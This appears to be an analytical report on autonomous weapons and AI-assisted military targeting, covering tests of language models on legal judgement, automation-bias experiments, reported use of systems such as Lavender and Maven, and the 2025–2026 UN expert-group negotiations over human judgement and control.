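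The small models matter because a drone that has lost its radio link must rely on the software it carries. When Li and colleagues compressed these models to use less memory, compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent. Stronger models have appeared since these tests in early 2026, and a munition would more likely use a specialised image classifier than a chatbot. But a high score by the largest model in a data centre would be weak evidence of how the software on board a weapon would perform.

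Li and colleagues also asked five models to judge whether plans were lawful, using 27 cases that experts had already decided. Without guidance, the models agreed with the experts 71 per cent of the time. With the lawyers' checklists, they agreed 89 per cent of the time. Judging by the reported error rates, about half the plans were lawful, so guessing would have scored around 50 per cent. The models therefore had some legal judgement of their own, but the improvement came from people who had already interpreted the law for them. Suchman could fairly cite this in her favour. (The main results have a further weakness, which is that three of the nine models also served on the panel that scored the plans.)

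Models have done less well in the related field of human rights law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) reports a pilot test on the human right to water, in which leading models answered about 50 to 57 per cent of structured legal questions correctly. Among the questions with fixed answers, they did worst on those that asked them to detect violations.

Almost all of these tests are limited because a person had already described the scene in words, and so had done much of the perceiving and some of the comprehending for the model. If a scenario mentions a hospital, for example, the model does not have to recognise one. *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested general models on images they had not been specifically trained for, and the best scored about 65 per cent on one of its datasets. Those models are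 now old and newer ones would probably do better, but no test here measured whether a model could watch a live scene, work out who was a fighter and predict what everyone would do next.

### What driverless cars can and cannot prove

Suchman says that engineers can make an autonomous system reliable only if they can specify and stabilise its surroundings. Driverless cars are a good test because they operate among people whose behaviour nobody has specified. Waymo, the largest American operator, has published safety analyses in which its cars have substantially fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The company did these analyses itself, but machines can evidently cope with a fairly open environment.

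Driverless cars have also had trouble with roadworks and emergency scenes, where the usual rules of the road don't apply. Most human drivers would know at once to stop at a row of police cars across a road, even if they had never seen one before. Suchman predicts this sort of trouble, and it can occur even in cars that crash less often than human drivers do.

Her remaining objections explain why success on the road might not carry over to war. One, from her 2025 chapter, is that machine learning does not solve the problem, because it relies on available datasets and people can respond to things that no dataset contains. Muki and Owolabi (2026) provide some evidence on both sides in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* They asked models to sort written reports of violence in Nigeria and Cameroon into categories such as battles and attacks on civilians. Small general-purpose models were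 right 62 to 79 per cent of the time, and one of them misclassified 18 per cent of battles as violence against civilians. Inserting loaded phrases into reports from Cameroon changed up to two thirds of a model's answers. Two models trained on more than 80,000 reports of African conflicts were right 94 to 97 per cent of the time, and the wording hardly affected them.

So good local data fixed most of the problem, without anyone writing a definition of a civilian. But at the start of a new war, an army won't have 80,000 reports from it that experts have already classified. Even the specially trained models remained biased. Muki and Owolabi found that in Nigeria they were 36.5 per cent more likely to class the same conduct as legitimate when it was by state forces than when it was by other armed groups. An army that used such a model would risk adopting one side's view of who the enemy is.

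Another objection is that enemies deceive. Other drivers seldom try to make a Waymo crash, but fighters have a strong reason to pass as civilians. When Li and colleagues replaced 40 per cent of the facts in their scenarios with conflicting reports, the best model's score for tactical quality fell from 0.84 to 0.48. Removing the same share of the facts only reduced it to 0.74. The models tended to pick one report and ignore the contradiction, whereas a cautious officer might have waited or asked for more information.

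People fall for tricks too, but when one soldier in a platoon is fooled, others may notice. Every copy of a weapon may fall for the same trick, and the uniform answers in Patel and colleagues' study suggest that even different models might.

Suchman's objection about trials is also strong, though she overstates it. Armed forces at war do gain experience of their weapons in use, but they often lack a reliable record of their mistakes. A car company learns that its car has hit someone, whereas after a strike in enemy-held territory the attacker may never find out whether the man it killed was a fighter, and may count him as one. Training a weapon on such records would increase its confidence in identifying fighters without improving its accuracy.

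Supporters of autonomous weapons could reply that a machine does not need to understand every situation. It could hold fire whenever it is unsure, as the rule about doubt would require anyway. This only works if the weapon can detect when it does not understand a situation, and the models that settled on one of two conflicting reports evidently could not. Tests could show whether designers can build that kind of caution, which is probably a better question than whether machines can ever have situational awareness.

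For now, the evidence supports Suchman's cautious claim much better than her bold one. She is right that supporters of autonomous weapons carry the burden of proof, because states already have a duty to review new weapons. A general expectation that AI will improve does not meet that burden.

### Arkin and the frightened soldier

The roboticist Ronald Arkin's book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), as Schieman summarises it, argues that a robot need not be perfect, only better than the soldiers who fight now. Arkin cites a US Army mental health survey in which soldiers who had served in Iraq expressed tolerance for abusing and torturing civilians. He argues that a robot would not act out of anger, fear or frustration, that it could combine information from better sensors, and that designers could make it more careful about civilian harm. Gordon Johnson, a Pentagon official,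 made a cruder version of the case in 2005, saying, "They're not afraid. They don't forget their orders" (quoted in *Warfare*, 2026).

This has obvious moral appeal. If an army could show that a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers did in the same circumstances, it would be hard to tell the survivors that the machine was unacceptable because it lacked judgement. By Wood's reasoning about the drone and the command centre, not using the machine might even be illegal.

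Schieman answers that soldiers who break the law nearly always understand what it requires, and that this understanding is a moral achievement machines have not matched. That is true, but it does not lessen the harm to their victims. A more practical objection is that Arkin's comparison is still hypothetical. Neither Drinkall nor Li and colleagues measured how soldiers would have done on the same tasks. Waymo can claim an improvement only because there are good records of how often human drivers crash, and there are no equivalent records of how well soldiers tell fighters from civilians.

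Removing fear does not require autonomy either, because the pilot of a remotely controlled drone is not in danger and can also wait before firing. Arkin's argument therefore supports autonomous weapons only where remote control is impractical, for example because the enemy is jamming the link, or where the machine would outperform even a calm person.

### Weapons aimed at unmanned objects

Suchman excludes from her argument defensive systems that respond to unambiguous signals from an unmanned device that poses an imminent threat. The clearest example is a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. A missile has no one aboard who must be identified as a combatant or a civilian, and few other things approach a ship at that speed.

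But she counts vehicles and buildings with people in them as human targets. Armoured vehicles have crews, so her argument covers the farmland mission. In this respect her prohibition is wider than the ICRC's proposal.

The exception is only as clear as the signals it depends on. In a simulated drone defence, *Engagement-Aware Agentic Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), three small AI models had to decide from images which contacts to attack. Some were decoys, either birds or civilian drones. Over 240 games the models attacked at most one bird, but each attacked civilian drones dozens of times or more. The birds had a distinctive shape, whereas the civilian drones differed from the hostile ones mainly in colour, markings and build. Nobody is on board a civilian drone, so attacking one by mistake is less serious than shooting a farmer. But it could still bring down a drone carrying medicine or drop burning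 wreckage on a street, and the law also protects civilian objects.

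## Whether a person in the targeting chain really controls the outcome

Armed forces that use AI for targeting generally promise that a person will approve every strike, which could protect civilians if software cannot reliably tell them from fighters. But approval protects civilians only if the person would notice a bad strike and stop it, and the evidence that people do so is mixed.

### A pilot who never sees the target

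In conventional air warfare, the person who releases a bomb often did not choose the target. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof, who drew on interviews and conversations with more than 50 military practitioners, described such a mission on an ICRC blog. An F-16 takes off on an overcast night to bomb a military compound. Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander have already approved the target. The pilot has a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the likely civilian harm and a list of recommended weapons.

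The pilot flies to where the bombs can reach the compound. A computer suggests when to release them, the pilot presses a switch, and the bombs steer themselves to the coordinates by satellite. Because of the clouds, the pilot probably won't see the compound or anyone near it. If planners expect little civilian harm, the pilot may not have to ask permission before releasing the bombs. The pilot never gathers intelligence or assesses whether the strike is lawful.

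The pilot's position looks a lot like that of the person at the "fire" button who, for Roff and Moyes, exercises no real control, though one could reply that the pilot knows what the target is and what the bombs will do to it. Ekelhof (2019), in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons*, argues against focusing on the pilot because control is distributed among the people who set objectives, develop targets, estimate damage and choose weapons. Some of them finish their work before anyone has decided which weapon to use. Ekelhof concludes that states should ask how the whole organisation controls its critical decisions, and warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of current practice could weaken existing law.

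Ekelhof is right about the pilot, but this means control over the strike is only as good as the planning. If families have moved into the compound since the planners last looked, nobody in the aircraft will know. Software now does part of the planning. If a program proposes the compound and the planners approve it without examining the evidence, the pilot is relying on planners who relied on the program, and no person has assessed the target.

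### How reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence should have prompted doubt. People may follow a wrong suggestion or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research that found more of these errors when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. This makes sense, because someone who has checked 200 suggestions and found them all correct has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Improving a targeting system could therefore make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

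People who supervise a machine also tend to lose track of the situation. In Endsley's model, they may perceive an alert but lack the comprehension they would have gained by doing the work themselves, so they have to work out what is happening when the alert appears. Tiredness can make this worse. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, an experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. The automatic cues meant to help them did not improve detection even when they were not tired.

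*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people followed a facial recognition system most when they had the least time. This mostly helped them, because the system was usually right. Time pressure did not significantly increase how often they accepted its errors, but the system made so few that the experiment could easily have missed an effect. However much time they had, people using the system were less accurate than the system alone, so adding a human reviewer does not necessarily reduce mistakes.

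Software can also limit a commander's choice before it presents a target for approval. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026) imagines a targeting screen on which an AI highlights a single building while the aircraft overhead run low on fuel. The commander may examine that building carefully and still not know which alternatives the software left out.

### Experiments with machine advice

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put people in charge of a simulated armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight images for about two thirds of a second each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed, and participants could change their answer. They then decided whether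 to fire a missile. The robot had described itself as fallible, but nobody told participants that its opinions were random.

There were 135 participants in the laboratory and 423 online, and the robot gave them random opinions. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in 58 per cent of cases in the laboratory and 67 per cent online. They reversed their decision about whether to kill in 62 and 67 per cent of cases. The online participants were right 65 per cent of the time before hearing from the robot, but only 41 per cent of the time after it disagreed, which is worse than guessing. When it agreed, participants became more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

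The participants had some reason to defer to the robot. The task was hard, they could not check the answer once the symbol had disappeared, and the online participants rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Holbrook and colleagues also stress that the task does not resemble real military procedures and that people with relevant expertise might behave differently. The experiment is good evidence that people who cannot check a machine's advice will often follow it, even when lives are supposedly at stake.

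Expertise may help only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced the share of mammograms rated correctly from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Unlike Holbrook's participants, the radiologists had the evidence in front of them.

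Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI switched after its advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. The differences are modest, though, and switching was often the right choice because the advice was sometimes correct.

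In a follow-up in May 2025, Kahn and colleagues separated good advice from bad. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 young people from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the comparison group did so in 9 per cent. The totals behind these percentages appear to include trials with correct advice. When the analysis covered only trials with wrong advice, cadets followed it in an estimated 8 per cent or so and the comparison group in about 18 per cent.

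Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training helps explain the gap, but admit they cannot prove it. The gap could also reflect the kind of person who becomes a cadet, or exist because the public took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that people distrust machines more often than they trust them too much. This conclusion is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, the figure seems to include people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

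The most realistic experiment is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. More detailed information eliminated the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky says legal scholars have repeatedly assumed automation bias in targeting without evidence, though he warns against relying too much on a single study.

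His criticism of the literature is fair, but an officer who prefers human sources isn't necessarily checking targets carefully. An officer could approve 70 per cent of the software's targets and 80 per cent of an analyst's without examining any of them. Closing that gap is an improvement only if the officer also gets better at rejecting bad targets. Participants in an experiment also don't face the workload of an officer reviewing hundreds of names in the first weeks of a war.

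These results conflict less than they seem to. People mostly resisted bad advice when they could quickly compare it with something clear, such as the shape of a wing. They followed it much more often when the evidence had disappeared or was hard to interpret. The tasks and participants differ too much to prove that this explains the difference, but intelligence about whether a man belongs to an armed group is harder to interpret than the shape of a wing, much as a mammogram is.

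### Patriot and the Vincennes

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. According to Horowitz and Kahn, the automated system that tracks aircraft and tells friend from foe made an error, and established practice was to rely on the automated settings. The computer classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A crew that believes a missile is coming towards it has a strong reason not to spend that minute checking for a mistake.

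The opposite error killed far more people in 1988, when the American cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Because the Patriot crews trusted their system too much and the Vincennes crew trusted theirs too little, general advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, would not have prevented both kinds of accident, but an independent source of information and the time to consult it might have.

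### Lavender and the twenty seconds

People who draw up target lists have more time than a missile crew facing an incoming threat, which may have only a minute to act. This is partly why reports about Israel's Lavender system caused so much alarm. The journalist Yuval Abraham described the system in +972 Magazine in April 2024, citing Israeli intelligence sources. According to Fortune's (2024) summary of the reports, Lavender learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from data such as photographs, phone records and social media connections, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The training data also included some civil defence workers, so the system could have learned to treat a rescue worker's habits as those of a militant.

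According to the extract of Abraham's report in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why someone was on them or examining the raw intelligence. One source said they normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure the person was male.

In twenty seconds, a reviewer can check a person's sex or match a name to a file, but can't listen to a few intercepted calls or find out whether a man keeps phoning a militant because they are brothers. Lavender reportedly marked some 37,000 people, and Abraham's sources put its accuracy at about 90 per cent. If that was right, about 3,700 people were listed by mistake, and checking for sex would not have removed any of the men among them. The 90 per cent figure also presumably measures links to Hamas, which employed civilians too, rather than whether each person was a lawful target.

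Reviewing 37,000 names for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, it would take about 6,200 hours, or roughly a week's work for 150 people. An army with a large intelligence corps could have managed that. If Abraham's account is accurate, commanders chose the faster pace, and the technology did not require it.

The Israeli army denies the account. According to The Washington Times (2024), it said it "does not use an artificial intelligence system that identifies terrorist operatives" and that analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) quotes the army describing Lavender as "simply a database". The army also told the Washington Post, in an investigation carried by the NZ Herald, that its tools had reduced collateral damage and made targeting more accurate. An intelligence official told the Post that an officer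 has to sign off on any recommendation.

There is some reason to doubt the most damaging reports. Kahn and colleagues think reports that operators had only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. Reviewers reportedly caught some errors in the army's AI tools, including a case where a tool mistook a list of school students sitting an exam for a list of possible militants. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concludes that nobody can fully check the claims without access to the systems, but judges that the evidence suggests speed mattered more than accuracy.

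The two accounts are partly compatible. An order to verify every target does not prove that tired analysts obeyed it, and an officer could sign off in 20 seconds. If commanders decided how much confidence was enough to bomb someone, they controlled the policy and should answer for it, but this would not mean that anyone had properly considered a particular man on the list.

Better review could not have solved every problem either. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. A reviewer who sees only a tool's output may miss the errors, because everything in the file comes from the same bad data and so agrees.

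### Targeting in Iran and Ukraine

The United States has since used decision-support software on a large scale in its war with Iran. According to Kahn and colleagues, its Maven Smart System helped get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days, which helped US forces attack thousands of targets in a short time. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, puts the pace at about 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. This average does not show how long anyone spent on a given target, because teams work in parallel and may have prepared many targets in advance.

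*Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) quotes the American admiral Brad Cooper, who said that humans would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could turn hours or days of work into seconds. It also reports that an army corps using Maven needed 20 people for targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003. Many of the 2,000 were support staff who would never have questioned a target. Still, if control is distributed among the people in the process, as Ekelhof argues, removing 99 per cent of them leaves far fewer who might notice a mistake. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes a remaining commander who has ninety seconds to decide and must answer for recommendations that they cannot fully audit.

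Shereshevsky is more worried about the number of targets than about automation bias. A traditional process might identify 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system could produce 50 a day. Armies need not attack every lawful target, and they used to leave many alone because they could not find them. Software removes that limit, so destruction could increase greatly even if people check every target properly. Shereshevsky and Shany suggest stricter rules on proportionality for strikes that rely on such software, such as a presumption that a strike is illegal if expected civilian harm exceeds a fixed number. Shereshevsky accepts that this could encourage an enemy to hide among civilians.

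Ukraine uses programs called Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Ukrainian and Russian forces have also fitted some small attack drones with software that homes in on a marked target after jamming cuts the radio link. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds, during which the pilot may be unable to call off the attack if a civilian appears.

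Even so, that pilot may have more control than a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on a name from a list, because the pilot saw the vehicle and chose it moments before the strike. The reviewer can stop the attack but may know almost nothing about the person it would kill. The pilot loses this advantage if the drone switches to a different vehicle.

### Does the work erode moral agency?

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to more than the errors. Her argument, in outline, is this:

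1. To act as a moral agent in war, a person must be able to recognise that killing is a moral decision, hesitate over it and refuse.
2. AI targeting systems present people as data to classify and rank, at a speed that suits the machine.
3. People who work inside such a system adapt to it, and come to treat killing as a technical task.
4. So a person can keep the formal power of decision while losing the capacity to use it morally.

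*Kill Lists*, in the London Review of Books, quotes a soldier from the reports on Gaza who said, "I have much more trust in a statistical mechanism," and added that the machine "did it coldly". The soldier seems to value the machine for making the killing easier to bear, which is the attitude Schwarz fears. The Australian Army Research Centre describes a similar worry, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling". Soldiers who leave hard choices to software may get worse at making them, and may take less care if they can blame the software afterwards.

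The experimental evidence does not clearly support Schwarz. Holbrook's participants were less willing to change their minds when they had first identified the target as civilian. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, participants often doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none described following it blindly. But people are poor judges of how much advice influences them. More importantly, these studies examined brief encounters with a machine, while Schwarz's argument is about what months or years of such work do to a person. To test it, researchers would have to follow the same analysts over time.

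It is also unclear how much of the problem is due to AI. The F-16 pilot on a cloudy night deals with coordinates too, and so do artillery crews. Decision-support systems change the role of the analysts and planners, who used to have to study a target to find it.

Others think that armed forces can fix much of this. An article in JUSTICE, a legal journal, recommends simulations that teach commanders to recognise when a system is behaving oddly and procedures that encourage them to question it, and says that the Israeli army already uses both. The West Point results give some support for training. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, which suggests that they paid attention to its reliability. The radiology results are a reason for caution, because even very experienced radiologists got most of the cases wrong that the machine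 got wrong.

Changes to the interface might do more. Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's recommendation, or showing it only on request. Their evidence comes from a study of planning healthy meals, so it may not carry over to war. Design can also weaken human control. A developer of Israeli intelligence software said that analysts distrusted recommendations that came from a model alone, so the developers displayed the name of a respected colleague who had looked at them first. This probably increased trust more than it increased checking.

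Slower procedures address the problem with Lavender most directly, and they are practical when a decision isn't urgent. They don't help a ship's crew facing a missile, and they sacrifice some of the speed that armies buy these systems for. More time also helps only if reviewers can see the underlying intelligence and are free to reject a target.

Armies could test whether their reviewers make any difference. If one in ten proposed targets is wrong and reviewers reject only one in a hundred proposals, they catch at most a tenth of the mistakes. Commanders could also add false targets to the queue, as airports add images of weapons to luggage scans, and count how many the reviewers reject.

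## What states have agreed to on human judgement and control

No international rule requires an army to check whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The closest provision, in a UN draft of December 2025, is that states should prevent and mitigate automation bias "as much as possible". Most of what governments have accepted about human control is similarly weak. The United States wrote its own policy and can change it, and the September 2026 report of the CCW's expert group is not binding. The exact wording of these documents still matters, because any treaty would probably start from it.

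### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban any type of weapon or require a person to approve each target.

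The directive's practical effect comes mostly from its review process. The under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve an autonomous weapon before it enters formal development, and a similar panel reviews it again before forces receive it. The officials check, for example, that the weapon will finish its attacks within a time and area that fit the commander's intentions, and will stop or request further input from the operator if it can't. They also check that it has been tested in realistic conditions and reviewed by lawyers. Supervised defences such as ships' anti-missile guns are exempt. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

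The loitering munition in the farmland mission would have to go through this process because it attacks vehicles and has no defensive role. If the officials approved it, a crew could launch it without a radio link and without seeing the vehicle it hits.

The 2023 revision kept the central phrase. It added an exemption for weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and required weapons that use AI to follow the Pentagon's ethical principles, which include making AI traceable and reliable. Tan (2026), in *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, says that President Trump signed a memorandum in June 2026 ordering a further update within 90 days, and that the government had not published one by late September.

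### Why Washington prefers "judgment" to "control"

In a 2018 working paper for the CCW, the United States explained why it refers to human judgement rather than control. An operator who presses a button by reflex whenever the machine recommends a strike controls the weapon but uses hardly any judgement. A commander who lets a missile steer itself gives up some control, but the missile may carry out the commander's decision more accurately than a person could. On this view, the decision to use force is what matters, and more manual control can make its execution worse.

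This is close to what Roff and Moyes say about the "fire" button, although they draw the opposite conclusion about which word to use. They include understanding in their definition of control, so the disagreement is partly about wording. The rest is about how much one decision can cover. Article 36 wanted control over individual attacks, whereas judgement "over the use of force" could be a single decision to launch a weapon that then spends half an hour searching for targets.

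American diplomats also objected on legal grounds in 2025. They wanted the UN text to keep to existing legal requirements and avoid "a subjective approach that varies in its implementation depending on the state", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. Austria replied that control was not far from existing legal concepts, citing the rules on precautions in attack. It added that new technology sometimes needs new concepts and that the CCW had introduced them before.

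The American concern about consistency is reasonable, but states can interpret "appropriate" just as differently. The United States more likely resists "control" because it could become a separate legal test, which a weapon might fail even if its users respected distinction and proportionality. "Judgment" is easier to treat as a description of what commanders already do.

### The draft of December 2025

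The expert group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, managed the disagreement by putting "judgement" and "control" in the same sentence. From 2024 he revised a "rolling text" after each round of talks. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) says that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law.

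The text follows what diplomats call the two-tier approach. As SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes it, the first tier prohibits weapons that nobody can use lawfully, and the second sets limits on all the others. For the second tier, the December text lists measures that states "should" take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations and giving due regard to ethics.
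- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Stop the weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in the field.
- Make sure that someone can deactivate it in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
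- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

The farmland mission could satisfy nearly all of this. It has a perimeter, a time limit, one warhead and a military type of target. The lack of a radio link would not matter if the munition destroyed itself after 30 minutes. The mission might not meet the measure on anticipating effects, because the commander knows nothing about the tractor or the ambulance. So even this fairly demanding draft did not require anyone to look at the vehicle before the strike. The draft is much closer to Horowitz and Scharre's position than to ICRAC's or Sharkey's, and it uses "should" where a treaty would use "shall".

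### From the July draft to the adopted report

In July 2026 the chair circulated a draft of the group's final report. According to the ICRC, paragraph 36 of the draft required human judgement and control and set out specific measures in four subparagraphs. Paragraph 39(c) required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapons operate. The December text's restriction to military objects had already been dropped, but the ICRC still wanted states to preserve the draft as a baseline. Human Rights Watch (2026) told the delegates to adopt the draft or something stronger, since "anything less would undo the progress" of 12 years.

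States adopted a weaker text. The chair made the first cuts in a revised draft, which he introduced on 3 September in a meeting transcribed as the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). He deleted a paragraph on manufacturing and other matters. The equivalent provision in the December text said that states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty, but the chair feared that "should" would weaken obligations states already had, so he dropped the whole paragraph. He also changed a requirement that people understand the weapons to a requirement that they *can* understand them, on the grounds that nobody can guarantee understanding.

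Switzerland called this version the minimum it could accept and warned against further deletions. The American delegate spoke favourably of the text but wanted it to state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law. He called this "a technical exercise".

The larger cuts came on the last day. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) summarises a Washington Post investigation based on documents and three people familiar with the closed meeting. American and Russian diplomats reportedly spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. The group had held 30 days of formal meetings over the previous three years. The UN had switched off its cameras and observers had left the room. Each of the two delegations had about ten legal experts, and Tan adds that smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes. The State Department, the Russian foreign ministry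 and the UN did not answer the newspaper's questions.

The table compares the two versions. It uses the Post's account, an assessment by Human Rights Watch (also summarised by IANS), and diplomats' statements from the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

| Subject | Before the final session | Adopted report | Reported origin of the change |
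|---|---|---|---|
| Human judgement and control | Required, with detailed measures | Still required, with less practical detail | Not reported |
| Human review of targets that AI identifies | Required before an attack | Removed | United States and Russia, according to the Post |
| Predictable and reliable operation | Required | Removed | United States and Russia, according to the Post |
| Ethical considerations | Included | Removed | United States and Russia, according to the Post |
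| Traceability and explainability | Required | Removed | United States and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Design and development of weapons | Included | Removed | United States and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Legal framework | International law in general | International humanitarian law | United States and Russia, according to Human Rights Watch |
| Weapons changing their own mission parameters | Restricted | Missing, according to France | Not reported |
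| Manufacture of unlawful weapons | Restricted | Removed by the chair | Unnamed delegations that objected to "shall" |

Austria's remarks give the Post's account some support. Its delegate said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name them.

The lost requirement for human review, which sounds like the most serious item, may have been weaker than the newspaper's summary suggests. The nearest provision in the December text called for a human to assess legal obligations regarding the effects of selecting and attacking targets, which a commander could arguably have done before launch.

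The cuts did not make any unlawful weapon lawful, because existing law still forbids weapons whose effects nobody can limit. They matter more for proving what happened, because if a munition hits the tractor and nobody can trace why, an investigator will struggle to tell a hidden fault from a reckless launch. Narrowing the legal framework also leaves the report with little guidance on policing, where human rights law sets the limits.

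The United States wanted "reliable" removed even though its own directive applies the same word to military AI. One explanation is that a government can waive or rewrite its own policy more easily than a text it has agreed with 127 other states. The chair had also acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard the terms in paragraph 39 as agreed terms of the law of war. On that view, reliability is good practice, and listing it beside legal duties would blur the difference. This position is coherent, but the report was not a treaty, and states could have labelled the terms as good practice instead of deleting them.

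According to the chair, the report keeps the prohibitions, a requirement for control and human judgement, measures to reduce risk at different stages of a weapon's life, and measures on responsibility and accountability. Italy's delegate said that humans exercise this judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If "indirectly" includes planning, the Dutch idea of a wider loop fits the report fairly well.

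The word order also seems to have changed. The drafts used "human judgement and control", but the chair and the American and Turkish delegates all called the agreed formula "control and human judgement". "Human" naturally modifies both nouns in the older phrase but may modify only "judgement" in the newer one. That would let a state argue that software can supply some of the control. States need not read it that way, and the French delegate took the report to confirm that humans exercise control over these weapons.

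Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the group's progress but was still a sufficient basis for negotiations. This verdict was milder than the organization's earlier warning implied. Campaigners had a practical reason for it, since rejecting the report would have left them with nothing to negotiate from in November.

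### What counts as an autonomous weapon in paragraph 25

The report also contains the first description of these weapons that the group has adopted by consensus. An AFP article in The Express Tribune (2026) treated this as the main result. Paragraph 25 describes "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that must be able to identify, select and attack a target with fatal results without a human operator intervening.

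Before the group adopted the paragraph, the chair put several understandings on the record, according to a United Nations transcript of 4 September. One was that whether a system counts depends on what it can do, whatever its designers built it for. A ship's gun with an automatic mode would therefore seem to count even while its crew aims it by hand.

Another understanding concerns targets that people have chosen themselves. If a crew spots four armoured vehicles leaving a village and sends a munition after those four, they are a "specific group of targets" and the description does not cover the system. If the crew tells the munition to attack any armoured vehicle in the area, the weapon chooses within a category and the description covers it. The description therefore covers the farmland mission. This distinction is helpful and largely agrees with the ICRC's definition, but a crew could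 still dispute how precisely it had identified the group.

In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari, a scholar of international law, considers the description a mixed success. One of his criticisms concerns the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", which suggested that a component counted only if the weapon needed it to work. Sari gives the example of a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The battery can fire without the data, so the station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but it might be under the new one.

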